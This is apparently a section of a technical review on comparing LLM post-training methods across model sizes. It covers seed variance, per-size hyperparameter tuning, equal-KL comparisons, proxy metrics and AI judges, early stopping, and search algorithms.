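Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point and each tuned score averages three runs. The standard error is then √(2/3), or about 0.8 points, for a gap at one size and √(4/3), or about 1.2 points, for the interaction. The table shows an example with invented scores.

| | A | B | A − B, with 95% interval |
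|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50.0 | 52.0 | −2.0 (−3.6 to −0.4) |
| Large model | 62.0 | 60.5 | +1.5 (−0.1 to 3.1) |
| Interaction | | | 3.5 (1.2 to 5.8) |

The interval for the interaction excludes zero, so A gains on B as the model grows. But the gap on the large model could be zero, so the data don't show that A is better there. To claim a reversal, the experimenter needs gaps with opposite signs and intervals that both exclude zero.

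Small gaps take many more seeds to measure. At this noise level, measuring a gap to within half a point would take about 31 runs per method at each size. Many post-training methods differ by less than 2 points after tuning, so results from three seeds will often be inconclusive.

The choice of scale for the score can create an interaction between method and model size, but not a reversal, because it doesn't change which method scores higher. If method A leads method B by 52% to 50% on a small model and by 96% to 95% on a large one, its lead halves in percentage points but nearly triples in log-odds.

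With three model sizes, the experimenter should decide in advance which gaps to compare, such as those at the largest and smallest sizes. Otherwise they may report whichever pair differs most. The interval covers only variation between seeds, and a different dataset or set of tests could change the result further.

### Compare methods at equal KL

Two methods can score differently because one moved the model further from the reference model. Comparing them at equal KL divergence from the reference helps identify this case. The experimenter samples answers from each run's saved checkpoints, measures each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference, and plots score against KL for each method. This requires sampling but no new training.

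If A's curve is above B's wherever they overlap, distance alone doesn't explain A's lead. If the curves coincide but the tuned scores differ, the search probably stopped one method too early or too late and should cover a wider range of learning rates or betas. Someone who sees this second pattern only on the large model should suspect the search there before concluding that size matters.

A comparison at equal KL shouldn't replace the tuned comparison, because any single KL value can favor one method, as Gao and colleagues warned. Comparing the full curves avoids this problem. The experimenter should measure KL on the same prompts for both methods and report it both per token and per answer, because one method may produce longer answers.

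### A comparison tuned at several scales

Wen and colleagues give an example of a tuned comparison across sizes, although in pretraining. They compared eleven optimizers on models of 130M, 300M, 520M and 1.2B parameters, with several amounts of training data for each.

In one comparison of optimizers, researchers began with six combinations of model size and data. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time and kept the new value only if the validation loss fell by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing improved. They then looked for settings that could keep a single value in every combination without raising the loss much. Muon needed a different value for each combination only for its learning rate, while AdamW needed different values for learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size. In six further combinations, they retuned only the settings that had to change.

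This procedure provides evidence on which nuisance settings can be fixed, and a post-training study could use it to decide whether batch size or warm-up needs retuning at each model size. Changing one setting at a time can miss good combinations, though. For example, the best DPO learning rate may depend on beta.

Tuning removed much of the newer optimizers' apparent advantage over AdamW. Several papers had claimed that their optimizer reached the same loss as AdamW with half the data. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a commonly used AdamW baseline could give a twofold speedup. Against well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and that lead shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2B parameters.

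Muon's shrinking lead over AdamW is a good candidate for a real size effect, because it appeared after separate tuning at the three smaller sizes. The evidence at 1.2B is weaker, because the researchers predicted each optimizer's settings from a formula fitted to the smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, part of the drop at 1.2B could be a tuning artifact. Their fitted curves also predict that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7B, but they trained no models of that size.

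### A design with 162 runs

Comparing two methods at three model sizes, with nine configurations and three seeds per configuration, takes 2 × 3 × 9 × 3 = 162 runs. The table lists how many runs each test needs.

| Test | What it rules out | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal search | One method got more tuning | 54 |
| Extended range | The best value was outside the range | Up to 54 more |
| Change the setting at one size | The shared setting alone decides the ranking | None |
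| Regret matrix | The reversal depends on which size supplied the recipe | None |
| Best score by number of trials | The reversal comes from a smaller search | None |
| Several seeds | Chance | 108 |
| Interaction with interval | The gap between methods didn't really change | None |
| Equal KL | One method only moved further | None, but extra sampling |

Extending the range in all six searches, with three new configurations per search and three seeds per configuration, could bring the total to 216 runs.

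Mahadik and colleagues' DPO runs on the Dolci data took about 32 GPU-hours each at 1.7B, 99 at 4B and 165 at 14B. If the second method needs the same compute per run, the 162 runs would take about 16,000 GPU-hours and the full 216 about 21,300, excluding evaluation. Starting at 0.6B would take less compute, but the chat rankings at that size depend on the judge.

By comparison, a fixed-recipe study that searched only at 1.7B would need 22 runs and about 1,100 GPU-hours. The tuned comparison's 162 runs would take about 1,700 GPU-hours on the UltraFeedback data, whose fewer and shorter examples make each run shorter.

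Seeds account for two-thirds of the 162 runs, and most of them go to configurations that lose. A reduced design drops the middle size and repeats only the configurations that matter:

| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Search nine configurations for each method at 1.7B and 14B, with one seed | 36 |
| Add up to three configurations for each of the four searches if the winner is at an edge | 12 |
| Retrain each size's winner at both sizes, with three new seeds | 24 |
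| Total | 72 |

This design takes about 7,100 GPU-hours, a third of the compute for the full design with extensions. It keeps the equal search, the extended range and the cross-applied winners, and new seeds remove the inflation from selection. It can't show whether the gap changes steadily between 1.7B and 14B, and searching with a single seed may lead to a configuration slightly worse than the best. Partial training runs, discussed in the next section, could reduce the search's compute further.

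Someone who only wants to check a published reversal can run a much smaller test. Training both methods at three learning rates on the 14B model takes six runs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. If the ranking changes with the learning rate, the reversal needs a tuned comparison to support it.

In the second form of reversal, a method helps at one size and hurts at another. The baseline is then the checkpoint before training, which has no settings to tune, so the full design needs only 81 runs.

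### What each outcome means

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The ranking reverses under a shared recipe but not after tuning at each size | The reversal is spurious |
| The ranking reverses after tuning, no winner is at an edge, and the intervals for the gaps exclude zero in opposite directions | The size effect is real for the data, tests and fixed settings used |
| The ranking is stable under a shared recipe but reverses after tuning | The shared recipe hid a real reversal |
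| The interaction excludes zero, but the gap at one size does not | The advantage changes with size, but a reversal is unproven |
| The ranking reverses after tuning, but a winner is at the edge of its range | Undecided until the experimenter extends the range |
| The ranking changes with the learning rate at one size, and the other sizes have no search | A reversal under a shared rate is weak evidence |
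| The reversal disappears when both sizes get the same number of trials | The reversal came from unequal search budgets |
| Every tuned gap has an interval that includes zero | The data can't rank the methods at any size |
| The methods match at equal KL but their tuned scores differ | One search probably stopped its method too early or too late |

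## Which scores and short runs can guide tuning at large sizes?

Even the reduced design in the previous section takes about 7,100 GPU-hours and stops at 14B, so most teams can't run a full search at 70B. With limited compute, the best-supported approach is to start several configurations on the large model itself, score them on the tests that the final comparison will use, and stop the weak ones after about 30% of training. Substitutes that need less compute are less reliable. In DPO, the configuration with the lowest validation loss is often a poor one, and in RL, some settings that lead early fall behind later.

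### Validation loss

Validation loss is the easiest score to compute because it needs no generated answers and no judge. Mahadik and colleagues measured each trained Qwen3 model's DPO loss on 1,300 held-out preference pairs, then checked how well the lowest-loss configuration at each size performed. Its mean regret was 0.50 on the static tests, 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.53 on all eleven, or roughly halfway from the best configuration to the worst. At 0.6B, the lowest-loss configuration performed worst on the chat tests.

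Losses at different betas aren't comparable, so the researchers also ranked learning rates by loss within each beta. From the smallest model to the largest, this ranking's correlation with the average score on all eleven tests was −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67. These figures are rough because each beta had only a few learning rates, but comparing at equal beta didn't make the loss a reliable predictor of test scores.

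They tried another score that takes little compute, the share of training pairs on which the model favors the preferred answer more than the reference model does. Multiplying the margin by beta doesn't change this share. Within each beta, its correlation with the average test score was 0.95 at 0.6B and 1.00 at 1.7B, but −0.23 at 4B, −0.40 at 8B and 0.11 at 14B. Someone who checked this score only on the two small models would have trusted it, but it would have been a poor guide to settings for the three larger ones.

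Validation loss works better for SFT, at least within one recipe. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared loss with judged quality in 220 results from the 8B Qwen and Llama models. GPT-5.5 graded each run's answers to 200 test prompts from the dataset used to train that run. With the model, dataset and choice of LoRA or full fine-tuning held fixed, lower loss went with higher grades. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning on Qwen to −0.88 for LoRA on Qwen.

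Lower loss did not always go with higher grades when models from different families were compared. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the datasets but got lower grades. Loss was also a doubtful way to compare optimizers. On Qwen3-8B, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on all four datasets, by up to 0.012 nats, but the graders' scores were about equal.

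*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* also gives a reason to expect weaker agreement between loss and grades elsewhere. The developers had revised the training answers until they passed the same kind of evaluation that later graded the models, so loss and grades partly measure the same thing. The fine-tuned comparison covers only 8B models, so it doesn't show whether loss remains a good guide at 70B. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that validation loss can diverge from the quality of generated answers, and that earlier projects instead used reward models or generated answers to choose checkpoints.

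The two losses probably behave differently because SFT loss measures how likely the model is to write a good answer, while DPO loss measures only the margin between two answers that someone else wrote. A model can widen that margin while its own answers get worse, as in Kruzhilov's two runs with equal losses but win rates 14 points apart.

Even in pretraining, the usefulness of validation loss depends on the held-out text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of different sizes and data strategies fell on a single curve relating loss to benchmark results. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that rankings by loss on held-out training documents agreed with benchmark rankings only 42% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% with selected web pages and 94% with selected code. The code figure is biased upward because the model's developers had picked those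 datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) explains how loss can rise while accuracy improves. Multiple-choice accuracy depends on whether the right option has a lower loss than the wrong ones, not on how low that loss is. If overtraining raises the loss on the right option from 2.0 to 2.5 and on the wrong option from 2.2 to 3.0, the validation loss gets worse. But the gap between the options widens from 0.2 to 0.5, so the model is more likely to choose correctly.

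### Chat tests, static tests and AI judges

If loss is a poor guide, the experimenter has to choose configurations by test scores. Mahadik and colleagues measured how well the tests agreed on which DPO configurations were best. The first two columns give the average rank correlation between pairs of tests. The last column compares the chat rankings from two AI judges, an 80B Qwen model and a 31B Gemma model.

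| Model | Between chat tests | Between static tests | Between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

The static tests hardly agree with one another. A configuration that helps with school math may well hurt commonsense reasoning, so the disagreement doesn't make them bad tests, but a recipe's score on one is a poor guide to its scores on the others. The chat tests agree much better, so the choice of recipe depends less on which test an experimenter uses.

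Agreement between chat tests doesn't prove that they measure quality. All four rely on an AI judge, and judges can share a bias, such as favoring longer answers. Using a second judge can rule out biases specific to the first, but not those they share. Chat tests can also disagree. On the 8B Llama model, AlpacaEval's ranking of the configurations had weak negative correlations with the other three, from −0.17 to −0.42. Leaving it out raised the average correlation between tests from 0.32 to 0.92, although the winning configuration stayed the same.

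The judges' disagreement at 0.6B matters most for anyone who tunes on a tiny model to save compute. On the Elo test, their top-five lists shared only one configuration, while two random lists of five drawn from nine would share about 2.8 on average. The researchers suggest that the answers from such a small model may be too alike for a judge to tell apart. Whatever the reason, a chat recipe chosen at 0.6B depends on the judge, even before anyone tries it on a larger model.

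### How a selection score can create a reversal

Even when each method is tuned separately and equally at every size, a false reversal can arise if the tuning score differs from the one used in the final comparison. In Mahadik and colleagues' sweep, the best learning rates for the chat and static tests differed tenfold at 8B but only twofold at 0.6B.

In the example below, a team uses static tests to choose learning rates for the invented methods A and B from earlier, then reports chat scores. B's tuned chat score is 2 points higher than A's at both sizes, but B is twice as sensitive to a wrong learning rate.

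| Model | Rate chosen on static tests | Best rate for chat | A's chat score | B's chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6 | 8e-6 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
| 8B | 4e-6 | 4e-7 | 55.0 | 52.0 |

The team would report that B is better on the small model and A on the large one, even though it searched separately at each size and found the best rate for the score it used. To avoid such a reversal, the team should choose rates using the same kind of test that it reports, but with different questions so that selection doesn't inflate the result.

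An average of many tests can cause a milder version of the problem, because the result depends on how the tests are weighted. Seven of the eleven tests are static, so static tests get 7/11 of the weight in a plain average. When Mahadik and colleagues instead gave the chat and static groups equal weight, the best learning rate fell from 2e-6 to 1e-6 at 4B and from 1e-6 to 4e-7 at 8B, and stayed the same at the other three sizes. Two teams could therefore report different trends with size from the same runs.

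Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that overall validation loss can fall smoothly while individual tasks improve, level off or get worse. A reversal on one task may not appear on another, so anyone who reports a reversal should name the test that showed it.

### Stopping runs early on the large model

A short run on the large model has an advantage over any search on a small one because it tests settings on the model being tuned. Mahadik and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout each DPO run and compared the ranking of configurations after about 30% of training with the final ranking.

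| Model | Dolci, all tests, step 600 of 2,031 | UltraFeedback, chat tests, step 144 of 469 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

At 4B, choosing the configuration that led at step 600 gave zero regret at the end. Copying the best configuration from the 1.7B model gave a regret of 1.00. (The first figure covers all the configurations tried at 4B and the second only the nine shared ones, but the contrast is far too large for that to explain.)

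Early rankings are least reliable at 14B, where they would save the most compute. They also fluctuate. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7B model's chat ranking at step 96 had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, but by step 144 the correlation was 0.72. On Dolci, the configuration that led at step 400 was also the best at the end for the 3B and 8B Llama models. At 1B, the configuration that finished best didn't take the lead until step 1,400, although the early leader's regret was only 0.145.

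The correlations may also make the method look better than it is. Each early score comes from the same run as the final score, so the same random seed affects both. If a seed helps a configuration at step 600 and still helps at step 2,031, the two rankings will agree even though a new seed might change both. Repeating a few configurations with new seeds would show how much of the agreement depends on the seed.

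Stopping a long run early differs from launching a short one because the learning rate follows a different schedule. In these experiments it rose for the first tenth of the run, then fell steadily to zero at the end. At step 600, 30% of the way through, it was still at 78% of its peak, and the steps so far accounted for about 45% of the learning rate summed over the whole run. A separate 600-step run would have reached zero by then, and would probably need a higher peak to do well, as the shorter UltraFeedback runs did. An experimenter should therefore set up each run at full length and stop it early.

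Stopping all 17 of the 14B runs at 30% and finishing only the best four would reduce their total compute from 2,809 GPU-hours to about 1,300, not counting evaluation. Finishing four is safer than finishing one because, with a correlation of 0.63, the run leading at 30% is quite likely not to end up best.

### Search methods

Random search is the simplest way to choose which configurations to try. The experimenter sets a range for each setting, draws configurations at random, usually on a logarithmic scale, and trains every one to the end. The trials don't depend on one another, so they can all run at once. Sixteen trials have an 81% chance of including at least one from the best tenth of the search space. The weakness of random search is that it doesn't use earlier results to choose later configurations, even when the good region is already clear from those results.

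Successive halving saves compute by stopping weak runs early. With 16 configurations, it might train all of them for 400 steps, continue the best eight to step 800, the best four to step 1,600, and the best two to the end at step 2,031. That takes about as much training as 6.7 full runs, instead of 16. ASHA, a widely used version, makes these decisions as results arrive, so processors don't sit idle waiting for slow runs. Either method can stop a configuration that starts slowly but would finish well, such as one with a low learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues put the first cut at step 400 because the chat rankings at step 200 were a poor guide at 8B and 14B.

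Model-based search starts with a few random configurations, fits a statistical model to their scores, and uses the model to choose promising new ones to try. TPE estimates where good and bad configurations tend to lie and favors points more typical of the good ones. CQR predicts the range of scores a configuration is likely to get, so it can also explore settings whose results are uncertain. BOHB combines model-based proposals with the early stopping of successive halving.

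Mahadik and colleagues compared these methods in simulation. They fitted four kinds of surface to the logged DPO runs at each size, which let them estimate the score of any learning rate and beta within the tested range. They ran each search with two parallel workers and repeated it with 25 seeds. One unit of budget was the time one full run takes, so eight units allowed about 16 full runs across the two workers. The table gives the gain over random search in the average chat score, measured in standard deviations across configurations. An asterisk marks a 95% interval that excludes zero.

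| Surface fitted to the logged runs | TPE | CQR | ASHA | BOHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (a smooth fit) | +0.05* | +0.08* | +0.08* | +0.10* |
| Nearest logged run | +0.04 | +0.09* | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Three nearest runs | +0.06* | +0.11* | +0.04* | +0.05* |
| Five nearest runs | +0.09* | +0.16* | +0.02 | +0.06* |

Only CQR beat random search on all four surfaces. The gains are modest, since random search found configurations about one standard deviation above the average. Gains also differ by model size. On the smooth surface, ASHA gained 0.29 and BOHB 0.24 at 14B, while no method showed a clear gain at 1.7B.

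With one unit of budget, enough for about two full runs, no method differed detectably from random search. The searches used most of their time before they had any results to guide them. A team tuning a 70B model is closer to this situation, so a cleverer search algorithm is unlikely to help it much.

The simulations can't establish how well the methods would work in practice. The surfaces interpolate between 10 to 18 real runs per size, each with one seed, so a lucky run looks like a good region every time a search visits it. The search ranges also came from grids that the researchers had already centered on promising learning rates. A team starting from a wider range would waste more random trials, which might make the adaptive methods look better.

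### Do early leads last in reinforcement learning?

Successive halving compares runs at the same point in training, which is fair only if good runs look good early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether they do, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of RL on mathematics problems. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems the model solves:

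pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches during training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The curve predicted long runs well when training was stable. For an 8B model, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645 and closely matched the rest of the 100,000-hour run. A power law fitted to the same data gave an implausible ceiling of 1.0. But these forecasts need half the run, so they save less compute than stopping at 30%, and each fit applies to only one model and dataset.

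Anyone comparing raw scores early would have picked the wrong settings. The table shows how much of its eventual gain each of three 8B runs had made after 4,000 GPU-hours, calculated from the constants published for those runs.

| Run | Ceiling | Share of gain made by 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: batch of 768, up to about 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 70% |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 15% |
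| Up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 12% |

The standard run leads early but finishes lowest. Three repeats of it suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so the final difference of 0.035 is probably real, though it is less than twice that error. The choice of score also matters, because runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-out training problems were still rising.

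The lead of one RL method over another also shrank between short and long runs. In runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that two newer losses, CISPO and GSPO, reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces mismatches between the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They then built a full recipe and removed one part at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Going back to DAPO or to lower precision left the ceiling about the same, within the 0.02 error. The order didn't reverse, and DAPO still learned less efficiently, but most of the apparent gain disappeared. The longer runs also used a better recipe, so we can't tell how much of the change came from run length and how much from the other improvements.

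A curve fitted to early scores can't predict some failures, such as when a GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more and more answers were cut off at the length limit. The researchers recommend watching the share of cut-off answers, since training usually went wrong once that share reached 10 to 15%.

The comparison also depended on settings that might seem minor. DAPO's upper clip limit changed the highest performance it could reach, while CISPO did about equally well with limits of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO worked poorly with a clip limit around 1e-4, the scale used in its original paper, and well at about 4e-3. A shorter study using the published value would have ranked GSPO too low.

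Evidence about other sizes is thin. Khatri and colleagues ran their recipe on one larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which is a mixture-of-experts model with 17B active parameters. The curve again predicted the rest of the run. Higher precision made little difference to the full recipe at 8B but improved results on Scout. GSPO runs sometimes collapsed at both sizes, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued them at 8B but not on Scout.

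These could be real size effects, but the two models also differ in architecture, and the paper lists a single RL learning rate, 5e-7, with no search at either size. A lower rate might have kept GSPO stable on Scout. The paper compares complete published recipes, including those based on GRPO and DAPO, only at 8B, so it doesn't test whether their order would hold on a larger model.
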